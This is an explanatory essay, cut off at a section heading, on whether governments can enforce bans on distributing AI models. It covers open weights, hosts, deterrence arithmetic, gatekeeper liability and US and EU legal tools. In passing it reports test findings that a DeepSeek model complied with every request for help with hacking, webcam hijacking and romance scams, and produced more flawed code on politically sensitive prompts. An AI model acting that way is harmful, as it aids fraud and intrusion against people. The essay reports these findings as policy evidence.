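# Enforcing Bans on AI Model Distribution: Why Firms Are Easier to Control Than Individuals

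## What a distribution ban covers and who can be made to obey it

A distribution ban makes it illegal to supply an AI model to other people. Some bans also forbid obtaining or running the model. The idea became a political issue in July 2026, when some US officials floated export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models in retaliation for alleged distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Nearly 200 American startups publicly urged President Trump not to impose a ban (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

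How far any such rule reaches depends on what a developer hands over when it releases a model, and on who holds it afterwards.

### Weights, files and hosted access

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions or even trillions of them until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The weights are stored in a large file or set of files, and anyone who has those files and the code to run them has the working model.

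The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research on AI risks, describes release options ranging from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone can take. The distinction that matters most for a ban is between hosted access and open weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. Some customers use an app, others connect their own software, and a few may adjust the model, but none of them receives the weights. With open-weight models, anyone can download the weights.

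With hosted access, every use passes through the provider's machines. The provider can refuse a customer, keep logs, change the model for everybody at once, or turn it off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 during a federal suspension in June 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration*, 2026). This control lasts only as long as nobody else has the weights, so theft could end it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

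Copying a published model file takes some bandwidth and disk space, and the copy works as well as the original. It runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. The developer also cannot fix a fault in other people's copies unless they choose to install an update. Holders can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. If a government deletes 9,999 of 10,000 copies, people can still make new ones from the copy that remains.

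### One model's route to its users

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows who handles an open-weight model between the laboratory and the user. Moonshot released it in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July.

The distribution chain starts with one actor, the developer. A ban at this stage would forbid a developer such as Moonshot AI to publish the weights or sell hosted access. Developers advertise their releases, so the state can see nearly everything it needs to enforce the ban. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026), a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, carried a countdown to the release and promised "open weights, released right here on this page". With just under seven hours to go, 1,821 people had signed up to be notified. For about ten days, a single order to Moonshot could have kept the weights private. Only China was well placed to give that order, since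 Moonshot is a Chinese company.

The next actor is the repository, the site that stores the file and offers it to the public. A ban would forbid it from doing either. There are few large repositories. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads by a team that included Hugging Face staff, described Hugging Face as the primary global platform for open-weight models since 2019. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models.

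Anyone can see which models a repository offers, but it is harder to establish who downloaded them. Some developers "gate" their models, requiring users to accept conditions or provide personal details before downloading. In the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand, gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, and those that asked for personal details only 1.2%. Hugging Face does have some trace of other users, since the study could count at most one download per user per day only if the site could tell users apart. But a pseudonymous account or network address is far from enough to establish someone's name and home address.

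Speed is a second difficulty at this stage. According to a report in a Chinese business newspaper, *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (李, 2026), nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download the K3 weights half an hour before they appeared. Hugging Face found that interest in open models generally peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. A takedown order that takes two months to prepare would usually arrive after interest had faded.

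A ban also has to define what counts as "the model". Volunteers and small companies compress popular models, convert them to other formats and retrain them for special purposes. Three groups that do this accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in the study by Longpre and colleagues, and the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba have more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. A ban that names only the original file does not cover these versions. If the ban includes derivatives, the repository has to search for many more files, and someone has to decide how much retraining makes a model new.

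Most people who use K3 never download it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on the day of release that the weights take up 1.56 terabytes. That is far more than an ordinary home computer can run. Most users instead go to a cloud host, a firm that runs the model on its own or rented servers and charges for use. So an open-weight model also has hosted access, but many unconnected firms can provide it. Willison counted seven hosts on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever host suits them. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* later listed 19. The chip company Nvidia added its own trial service on 20 August (NVIDIA, 2026).

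A ban at this stage would forbid hosts from running K3 for customers, and perhaps forbid cloud companies from renting machines to hosts that do. The state can see much of this activity because hosts publish their catalogues and prices and bill their customers. But an order against one host would achieve little, because OpenRouter automatically sends requests to another host when one fails, and the busiest listing for K3 carried only 14.4% of the traffic there. The order would have to cover all the hosts within the state's reach, or OpenRouter as well.

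This stage may be less concentrated than figures for the whole cloud market suggest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together took 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, according to market data in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). But the K3 hosts that OpenRouter names include much smaller specialists, such as Chutes and DigitalOcean, so orders to those three companies alone would miss part of the supply. Moonshot's licence helps identify other hosts. Under its terms, which Willison quotes, a company that sells access to models and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot will therefore have a list of the large hosts that comply.

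The next group is business users, which a ban would forbid to build the model into products or use it internally. 财联社's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026) reported that the coding-tool company Cursor and Cognition, the maker of a software agent called Devin, both announced support for K3 on the day the weights came out. Business users number at least in the thousands. Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face, although an account does not prove that a firm uses any given model. The state can see some business use more easily than other use. Cursor told its customers which model it had added, and a firm that rents K3 from a host appears in the host's billing records, but a firm that runs the model on its own servers for internal work may appear only in its own records.

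Individuals are the last link in the chain, and a ban at this level would forbid them to download, keep, share or run the model file. Nobody knows how many people that would cover. Hugging Face's 13 million users give a sense of the scale, but many of them have no interest in any particular model, and the figure leaves out people who got a copy from a friend. Repositories log downloads, but copying a file from a friend's disk leaves no such record, and running the model at home sends no signal to any company or agency. The state would have to learn of that use from an informant, from a search conducted for some other reason, or from what the person does with the output.

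### Why firms are easier to control

A ban is easier to enforce against firms than individuals mostly because there are nineteen hosts and millions of possible downloaders, but firms and individuals also differ in other ways.

A firm has a registered name and an address where an official can deliver an order. It usually expects to stay in business, so the threat of a future penalty affects what it does now. It owns things a court can seize, such as bank balances, servers and money that customers owe it. It also depends on other organisations that have their own reasons to care whether it obeys the law. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes research by the law professor Rory Van Loo on how banks watch their borrowers for illegal activity that might reduce the value of the collateral, and how insurers watch their customers for breaches that might lead to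 a payout. A cloud host that defied a ban would risk losing its loans, its insurance and its contracts with larger customers well before a court reached a verdict.

Firms also find it hard to hide their use of a banned model from their own staff. If a firm runs a model of K3's size for paying customers, engineers have to install it, accountants have to bill for it and salespeople have to describe it, and all of them leave records. Any of these employees may report the firm, whereas someone who runs a model alone has no colleagues to report them. The law protects whistleblowers and in some cases pays them.

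None of this helps against a firm beyond the government's reach. Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a US ban can reach repositories and the big cloud companies, and that the real gap in enforcement is offshore facilities, companies and customers. Firms can also organise, so although they are the easiest to control once a rule exists, they may be the best placed to stop it from being made. The startups' campaign of July 2026 came from firms of this kind, and no comparable group of hobbyists backed it.

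### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of when a threat of punishment works. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, treats an offender as someone who weighs costs and benefits like anybody else. In the notation that Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker’s Crime and Punishment* sets out for students, p is the probability that the state catches an offender and f is the cost to the offender of being caught, in money. In the simplest version:

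expected penalty = p × f

A person who cares only about the average outcome will break the rule if the gain, g, is larger than p × f. To deter that person, the state needs a penalty of at least g / p.

In Becker's model, raising the probability of conviction (p) costs the state money for police and investigators. Raising the penalty (f) costs little if the penalty is a fine, because a fine transfers money and uses up few resources. The model therefore favours rare detection and heavy penalties, but a ban on individual possession shows the limits of that approach.

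In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a million people have downloaded a banned model, and each values it at $200. An agency can investigate 500 people a year, picks them at random and always proves its case. Each downloader's yearly chance of being caught is then 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The penalty needed to deter a $200 gain is $200 / 0.0005 = $400,000.

Few people could pay a fine that large. If a court can take $20,000 from a typical downloader, the agency can threaten an expected loss of at most 0.0005 × $20,000 = $10, which a person who stands to gain $200 will ignore. For a $20,000 fine to deter that person, the probability of detection would have to rise to 1%. That would require 10,000 investigations a year, twenty times what the agency can do. At 500 a year, investigating all million downloaders would take 2,000 years. Prison could be a harsher penalty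 than losing everything the offender owns, but it is expensive for the state, and a court may well be reluctant to impose a long sentence for a $200 gain.

The example is crude, and the penalty needed to deter someone could be higher or lower than $400,000. An agency would go after people who share the file openly rather than choose at random, so their risk would be much higher than one in 2,000. Cautious people might be deterred by a smaller penalty, but people who enjoy a gamble would not. In Becker's model, people who enjoy a gamble respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment.

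Now suppose that the same million people reach the model through one host. The host advertises the model, so the probability of detection is close to 1, and the agency needs one case instead of a million. If the host makes $10 a year from each user, it gains $10 million, and a penalty above that amount makes the service unprofitable if it is certain to be imposed. With 19 hosts, the agency would need 19 cases, which is under 4% of its yearly capacity. The order doesn't change the users' wish to have the model, however. Those who can get the file and run it themselves may do so, and the agency would then have to pursue them individually.

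### Liability for gatekeepers

If the people who misuse something are hard to catch, the law can turn to somebody whose help they need. The best-known analysis of this strategy is *Gatekeepers* (1986), in which the law professor Reinier Kraakman asked when the state should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but might be able to prevent. His examples were accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire immigrants who lack permission to work. A gatekeeper can stop the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, a fraudulent company cannot sell its shares without the auditor's signature.

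Kraakman set four demanding conditions for the strategy. The misconduct must be serious, and ordinary penalties must fail to deter it. Gatekeepers must lack sufficient reason of their own to step in. They must be able to block wrongdoers reliably, even when wrongdoers can turn to other suppliers. And the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Repositories and cloud hosts easily meet some of these conditions. The deterrence example shows how ordinary penalties fail, and a host that charges for every request has little commercial reason to turn customers away. Repositories and hosts differ in how reliably they can block access. A repository controls a convenient source of the file, but once thousands of people have copies, a determined person can get one elsewhere. A host controls the machines that run the model, which are much harder to replace than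 a download link when the model is as large as K3. The host is therefore the better chokepoint, meaning a stage with so few actors that a rule on them affects most users. For a small model, the host may not be a chokepoint at all.

How hard it is to detect violations depends on what the government requires. A host can obey an order to stop offering a named model with almost no judgment, by finding the model in its catalogue and removing it. A host that is liable for what customers do with a permitted model is in a position much closer to that of Kraakman's accountants and lawyers, because it has to work out who its customers are and what they intend. It may protect itself by refusing lawful customers who look risky.

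### Three aims of a ban

Whether a ban works depends on what it is for, and governments and their critics often have different aims in mind.

One aim of a ban is to end commercial use by removing the model from products, company offices and hosts' catalogues. For this aim, only firms need to obey, so the ban can succeed even if a few hobbyists keep copies at home. The startups that opposed a US ban evidently expected it to have a real effect, since they warned, according to Constantin, that it would put hundreds of them out of business.

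A government may instead want to slow a model's spread, so that fewer people get it or they get it later. A ban can partly succeed at this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has stored or reposted. A few months' delay may be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

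The most ambitious aim is to keep a capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, from every dangerous person. Partial success counts for much less here. Suppose that 100 people would use a model for mass harm, and that a ban has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one would probably get through. In reality the attempts are not independent, because one person who obtains the weights can pass them to the rest.

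Much of the dispute in the summer of 2026 came from confusing these aims. In a July statement, Anthropic, which sells hosted access to its own models and so competes with open-weight ones, rejected a ban on the use of Chinese models by American businesses. It argued that such a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". MacCarthy also thinks banning open models as a class is a terrible idea, but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment, and expects this to make them much harder for bad actors to get. The two positions are compatible. Anthropic was writing about a rule for business users, which serves the commercial aim. MacCarthy wants a rule for repositories and cloud hosts, which dangerous people also use, so it could slow them down without stopping all of them.

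## The view that controlling firms is enough

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI at work, argued that a ban on an AI model can work if companies obey it, even though individuals can still download the model. He endorsed a proposal that would bar businesses from using models the government had not approved. Individuals would face severe penalties only if they intended harm, so someone who ran an unapproved model at home out of curiosity would have little to fear.

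### Why compliance by companies might be enough

Many people use Chinese models without knowing it. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, has several examples. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to power its customer service agent, the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks through Kimi, and the maker of Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. A traveller who complains to Airbnb may well be talking to Qwen. If Airbnb had to drop the model, its customers would stop using it there the same day, and officials would not need to identify any of them.

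Several of the dangers that worry US officials also arise mainly in companies. China hawks fear that American firms will come to depend on cheap Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, also warns about insecure code, since code written at a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. It cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A hobbyist who uses the same model to write a chess program adds almost nothing to either danger, so exempting hobbyists weakens the ban very little.

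A business ban would also reduce the developer's revenue. Moonshot requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, but American hosts barred from selling K3 would have no reason to sign, and Moonshot would lose whatever income they would have brought in. Companies also do much of the work that makes an open model convenient to use, and some would presumably switch to other models. Firms outside the United States could keep working with K3, though, so Moonshot's loss might be modest.

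The word "unapproved" matters in the proposal because a company would have to show that its model is on a list of approved models. With a list of banned models, the government would have to recognise every retrained and converted version of each one. Requiring approval does burden harmless users. A small firm that retrains an open model to read its own invoices has made a new model, and it would need either an approval or an exemption for minor changes.

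The rule also needs a body to approve models. The US body best placed to do this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group within the Commerce Department. According to the former official's essay, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat inside the department for months. If approval were slow, the rule would in effect ban nearly every new model. The essay estimates that a robust testing operation would cost $60 million a year, which is small beside what companies spend on AI.

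Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for models from every country. A model could enter the US market after passing tests for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and escape from human control, and the authorities could withdraw it if later testing found a flaw. China already requires approval before release, though for different reasons. A developer must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and satisfy the agency's content rules before offering it to the Chinese public.

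The line between a business and an individual is not always clear. A freelance programmer who runs an unapproved model at home and sells the resulting code is a business for tax purposes, but is as hard to observe as a hobbyist. An employee may also run such a model on a private laptop and paste its answer into a company document, which the company can forbid but not easily detect. Controlling firms would probably still remove unapproved models from most products and large offices, where many people would have to keep their use secret.

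### The measures shelved in 2025

US officials considered ways to pressure companies to stop using Chinese models well before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026, describes four measures that the administration considered in 2025 and then dropped.

The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports of US items need a licence. The list formally restricts what Americans send to the listed firms, but Axios's source expected the move to effectively cut off American access to the models. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public advisory on the threat from Chinese laboratories, which would not have banned the models but would have given cautious legal departments a reason to reject them. The White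 House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Commerce also circulated draft rules within the administration that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026, and Axios reported that momentum for a ban was building again.

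The order on hosts could have ended most American hosting of Chinese models without banning any of them, because it would have moved risk from the customer to the host. At present, customers bear most of that risk. Microsoft's documentation, which the former official's essay quotes, states that models Microsoft does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the safety evaluation to the customer.

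An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A large host makes $3 million a year in profit from a Chinese model. Each year there is a 2% chance of a security breach that causes $200 million of damage. While customers bear the damage, the host keeps its $3 million. Once the host is liable, its expected loss is

0.02 × $200 million = $4 million a year,

which is more than the profit, so the host drops the model or raises its price. Real hosts would be in a worse position than this one, because nobody knows the 2%. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and no engineer can read through them to rule out a hidden fault. Without a record of past claims, an insurer would probably charge a high premium or refuse. A promise to guarantee security is also stricter than a duty to take reasonable care, since a careful host that suffers a breach has still broken its promise.

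Liability has less effect on a host with little to lose. Suppose a small specialist makes $300,000 a year from the same model and owns assets worth $5 million. A court can take at most $5 million, so the specialist's expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000, and it stays in business. The order might therefore have driven out the companies with the best security staff and left the market to smaller ones, unless it also required every host to carry insurance.

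An order about hosting models for customers would probably also have missed firms that run models on their own machines. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns Reuters, runs a heavily retrained version of Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure. Airbnb, by contrast, told Reuters that its Chinese models run only through approved American service providers, so Airbnb's access would have depended on what those providers decided.

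By November 2026 the administration was considering a milder measure. According to AsiaOne, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan relies on embarrassing companies, and they do seem sensitive to that. Asked about the plan, Airbnb said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Yet the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, after months of hostile statements from Washington. Public pressure may work on a household brand but have little effect on a software developer choosing the cheapest model that does the job.

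### How the ICTS rules work

The supply-chain powers behind Commerce's draft are the most direct route to a ban on American hosting. Officials call them the ICTS rules, after "information and communications technology and services". They rest on a 2019 executive order, which relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law that lets the President restrict dealings in foreign property during a declared emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, also has an office that administers the ICTS rules.

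The current procedure appears in the Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024). It covers any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of such technology, and it extends to hosting applications for consumers to download. The supplier must have ties to a foreign adversary, a category that includes China and Russia, and the list of covered technologies names artificial intelligence. A case against a model would go through these steps:

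1. Commerce gathers information from other agencies, from companies or through its own investigation. It can demand documents and testimony under oath.
2. It opens a review and decides whether the rules cover the transaction, whether the supplier has the necessary ties to an adversary, and whether the risk to the United States is "undue or unacceptable".
3. If the answer to all three is yes, it sends a written assessment to other agencies, which have 21 days to comment. Commerce may go ahead whatever they write.
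4. It prepares an Initial Determination that proposes either a prohibition or conditions, and gives the agencies at least another 21 days' notice before serving it. If the American users are too many to identify, Commerce can serve the supplier alone.
5. The parties have 30 days to respond, and Commerce can allow them up to 30 more.
6. If they respond, Commerce seeks the agreement of the other agencies, and may treat 14 days of silence as consent.
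7. It issues a Final Determination, normally within 180 days of serving the initial one, and publishes any prohibition.

Anyone who then breaks the prohibition risks a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

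If the agencies use all their time and the supplier never responds, the waiting periods total 72 days (21 + 21 + 30), not counting the time Commerce needs to investigate and write. Even a case that began on the day of a model's release would outlast the roughly six weeks of interest that a new open model usually attracts. Commerce may depart from the procedure if following it would probably cause unusual and extraordinary harm to national security, so it could issue an order faster in an emergency.

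#### The Kaspersky prohibition

Commerce issued its first Final Determination in June 2024, under an earlier version of the procedure, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), it did so because Russian law could compel Kaspersky to hand over information, and because antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, so the company could take data, install malicious software or withhold updates. Kaspersky had to stop selling to Americans, and from 29 September 2024 it could no longer send updates to software they already had.

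BIS urged people and businesses to switch to another product, but said that those who kept using Kaspersky would face no legal penalties and would bear the security risk themselves. THE Journal's *Feds Ban Kaspersky Sales, Citing 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024) reported that anyone who continued to sell, resell, integrate or license the affected products for US customers after the deadline faced civil and criminal penalties. Commerce was more lenient toward users than the proposal Mollick endorsed, since it exempted businesses that used the product as well as individuals.

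The government could be lenient with Kaspersky's users because antivirus software becomes less useful without descriptions of new viruses. It protects its owners a little less each week, and most eventually replace it. Model weights keep working without updates, so a copy of Kimi K3 cut off from Moonshot will write the same code next year as it does today, although people may abandon it when better models appear. If Commerce used the Kaspersky approach on an open-weight model, sales and hosting would stop, but the users it excused would still have a fully working model.

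#### The connected-vehicle rule

Commerce can also prohibit a whole category of technology, as it did for cars in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) bars manufacturers from knowingly importing or selling cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian software for wireless communication or automated driving. It also bars importers from bringing in the corresponding communication hardware, but it places no duties on drivers. Thompson Hine's *BIS Publishes Final Rule Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Connected Vehicles* (2025) reports that the software ban begins with model year 2027 and the main hardware ban with model year 2030.

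Companies do most of the enforcement work. Before the first sale of each model year, a manufacturer must certify to BIS that it has checked its supply chain and that the covered software has no prohibited origin. It must produce the evidence on request and can be penalized for a false certificate. A similar rule for AI would require a company such as Cursor to certify which model its product is built on. BIS would then need to check certificates, which is much easier than working out a model's origin from its answers.

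A category rule takes longer to write than a single order, but it applies to new products as soon as they appear. Commerce first asked for comments on connected vehicles in March 2024 and published the final rule ten and a half months later. If a comparable rule had covered models from Chinese developers, American hosts could not have offered Kimi K3 even on the day of its release.

The vehicle rule exempts open-source software, meaning software whose complete source code anyone may use, modify and share, unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. Whether open weights would meet that definition is debatable, since people can download a model's weights without receiving the code and data that produced them. If Commerce copied the exemption and applied it to weights, it might exempt the original Kimi file but still cover a closed product that a company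 had built from it, such as Composer 2. That could be sensible if the government is mainly concerned with hidden Chinese components in American products, but it would defeat a ban meant to keep the model off American servers altogether.

The former State Department official thinks the ICTS rules could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models and from sending requests to servers in China. The official uses Kaspersky as the template for a case against a named developer such as Moonshot, and connected vehicles as the template for a rule based on test results. But the official predicts that a rushed ban would fail, because it could not recall weights that people have downloaded and would look arbitrary without published evidence.

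The government also faces a legal obstacle. IEEPA does not let the President regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. A developer or host could argue that model weights are informational materials too, and no court has settled the question.

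### The TikTok statute

Congress removed that obstacle for TikTok in April 2024 by passing a separate law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 2025 to sell the app. If ByteDance did not sell, American companies would have to stop helping TikTok reach its users. The law created no offence for the app's users, who numbered about 170 million in the United States.

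The duties fall on app stores and internet hosts. App stores may not distribute, maintain or update the app for people in the United States, and internet hosts may not provide the services that make this possible. According to the business-data company WireScreen, hosting here includes file hosting, cloud hosting, rented virtual servers and the name servers that direct a browser to a website.

Diamond (2024), in *President Biden Signs Law That Includes Provisions to Ban TikTok*, explains the penalty. The maximum is $5,000 multiplied by the number of US users who accessed, maintained or updated the app. If a store's violation let ten million people update TikTok, it could owe

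10,000,000 × $5,000 = $50 billion.

Even if the store's lawyers thought the government had only a 1% chance of ever collecting, the expected penalty would be $500 million. The formula deals with the problem of many users and few officials because the company's penalty grows with each user, and the state doesn't have to find each one as it would under a ban on possession.

As it stands, the law would not cover an open-weight model, because it applies to websites and applications, and a file of weights is neither. Congress could write a similar law for models, with repositories taking the place of app stores. Courts would then have to count users, which is easy for a host that bills its customers but harder for a repository that doesn't require visitors to give their names.

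The statute took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. TikTok shut down its American service on the evening of the 18th, and Apple and Google removed the app from their US stores. Their compliance required no police visits and did not depend on individual users choosing to obey the law.

The government then declined to enforce the law. On 19 January, the day before he took office, Donald Trump promised that companies would face no liability for keeping TikTok running, and the service returned within hours. On the 20th he ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google were more cautious than TikTok's hosts and kept the app out of their stores. Trump's promise had not repealed the law, and a later government might have sued them for violating it. The two companies restored TikTok only on 13 February, after receiving assurances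 from the Justice Department.

The weeks in between show what a ban at the app stores does by itself. People who already had TikTok could keep using it. Those who had deleted it could not reinstall it from the app stores, so on 7 February TikTok began offering Android users an installation file on its website. Installing the app this way took a few more steps than using a store, but no special skill. iPhone users had no comparably easy alternative, because Apple controls what they can install. Most computers that run AI models are more like Android phones in this respect.

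Trump extended the pause in April, June and September 2025, although the statute allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days and on certain conditions. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. Supporters of the law can fairly say that the threat eventually produced a sale. But for most of the intervening year, companies openly did what Congress had forbidden, with the government's encouragement. A ban that works through a handful of companies is easy to impose, but a President who dislikes it can also suspend it by sending those companies a few letters.

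### App blocks and market access outside the United States

Other governments have used similar pressure on DeepSeek, whose chat app became popular worldwide in January 2025. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. In February, South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended while it examined how the app handled personal data. South Koreans who already had the app could still use it, and downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. In June, a data protection official in Berlin reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful content.

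None of these actions removed DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face, and the regulators had little reason to seek their removal, because they objected to the transfer of personal data to China. Someone who runs the weights on a private computer sends DeepSeek no data, and neither does a customer of an Italian company that hosts the model in Milan. An app block can therefore fully meet the privacy objection and leave the model as available as before to anyone with the right equipment, so these blocks should not be counted as failed attempts to ban a model.

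The US government has gone further, but only for its own offices. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, reported that a Department of Homeland Security order from late July 2026, which became public in October, told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, pointed out that such products are hard to track and that the order does not cover private computers or personal use. An agency may have to ask its supplier, which may have to ask its own supplier. This difficulty exists even inside government. According to AsiaOne, Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations.

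The European Union has the broadest power over market access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information from the provider (the company that places the model on the European market) and evaluate the model. Under Article 93, it can then require the provider to meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

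A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below €500 million in turnover, the €15 million limit applies, so smaller companies risk a larger share of their turnover. The maximum is €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover and €15 million, or 30% of a year's turnover, for a startup with €50 million.

The Act also treats private users much as the Kaspersky order did. Its obligations for users of AI systems do not apply to individuals acting for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission can keep a model out of European commerce without making it illegal for people to run it at home. Its powers are weakest against a foreign developer that gives weights away, has no European assets and does not care about European customers. Such a developer could ignore the fine. Article 93 also mentions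 recalling a model, but the developer could not recall copies already downloaded even if it wanted to.

### When governments spare the firms

The case for controlling firms assumes that governments will use the control they have, and the American record on Chinese models gives some reason to doubt this. After the four measures of 2025 failed, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that stole American technology through distillation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*). That same week, the administration declared its general support for open-weight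 models. By late November, AsiaOne reported, officials had still taken no punitive action against a Chinese AI company.

Individuals can escape a ban because nobody can find them, while companies can escape one because officials know exactly what it would cost them and hear their objections. *Regulate, Don't Ban* reports that the industry letter against restrictions began with 179 AI companies, and that Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI later joined. Some of these companies opposed restrictions even though they sell models that compete with the Chinese ones and might have gained from a ban. Foreign governments can also retaliate on a company's behalf. Beijing has promised to protect Chinese businesses' lawful interests, but it has no similar reason to defend an American who runs Qwen at home.

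This objection is weaker than it may seem. A government can reverse a decision not to enforce a rule, but it cannot punish offenders it is unable to find. The departure of Krishnan and others might yet lead this government to change its mind, and a serious attack that investigators traced to a Chinese model could change the politics in a week. Still, predictions of what a business ban would achieve should allow for the likelihood that it will come late, contain exemptions and lapse when it becomes inconvenient.

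Even a fully enforced business ban would serve the three aims a government might have to different degrees. It would almost entirely achieve the first, ending commercial use. Companies would remove the model from their products, which would reduce the dangers of dependence and insecure business code. A few freelancers and disobedient employees would make little difference.

Controlling firms also partly serves the second aim, slowing the model's spread. Hosts are businesses, so under the proposal Mollick endorsed they could not run an unapproved model for anyone, including private customers. An individual who wanted to use a model as large as Kimi K3 would have to use a foreign host or find enough hardware to run it. The ban would hardly slow the spread of a model small enough to run on a laptop, as long as some repository, at home or abroad, still offered the file.

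A business ban is poorly suited to the third aim, keeping a dangerous capability from everyone who would misuse it. A criminal group does not need a trading licence or a supplier's approval, and it will not submit a certificate to BIS. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that one DeepSeek model in CAISI's tests complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can still ask it for the same help after the ban.

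The proposal relies on the severe penalty for individuals who intend harm. It may well deter some people, but it does not make the others easier to find. By the time police learn what someone intends, that person may have had the model for months.

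## The view that published weights cannot be recalled

Many opponents of a ban accept that a government can stop companies from hosting a model, but object that the model will survive because people have already saved the weights on disks that officials cannot find. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments treat open-weight models, assumes that nobody can recall weights after release. The technology companies that campaigned against restrictions in July 2026 concede this too. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Microsoft, Nvidia and many others signed, describes released weights as "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions as "difficult to trace or reverse".

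On this view, a ban takes the model away only from people who obey the law. How serious that is depends on how many copies survive, how long they stay useful and who keeps using them.

### How copies multiply
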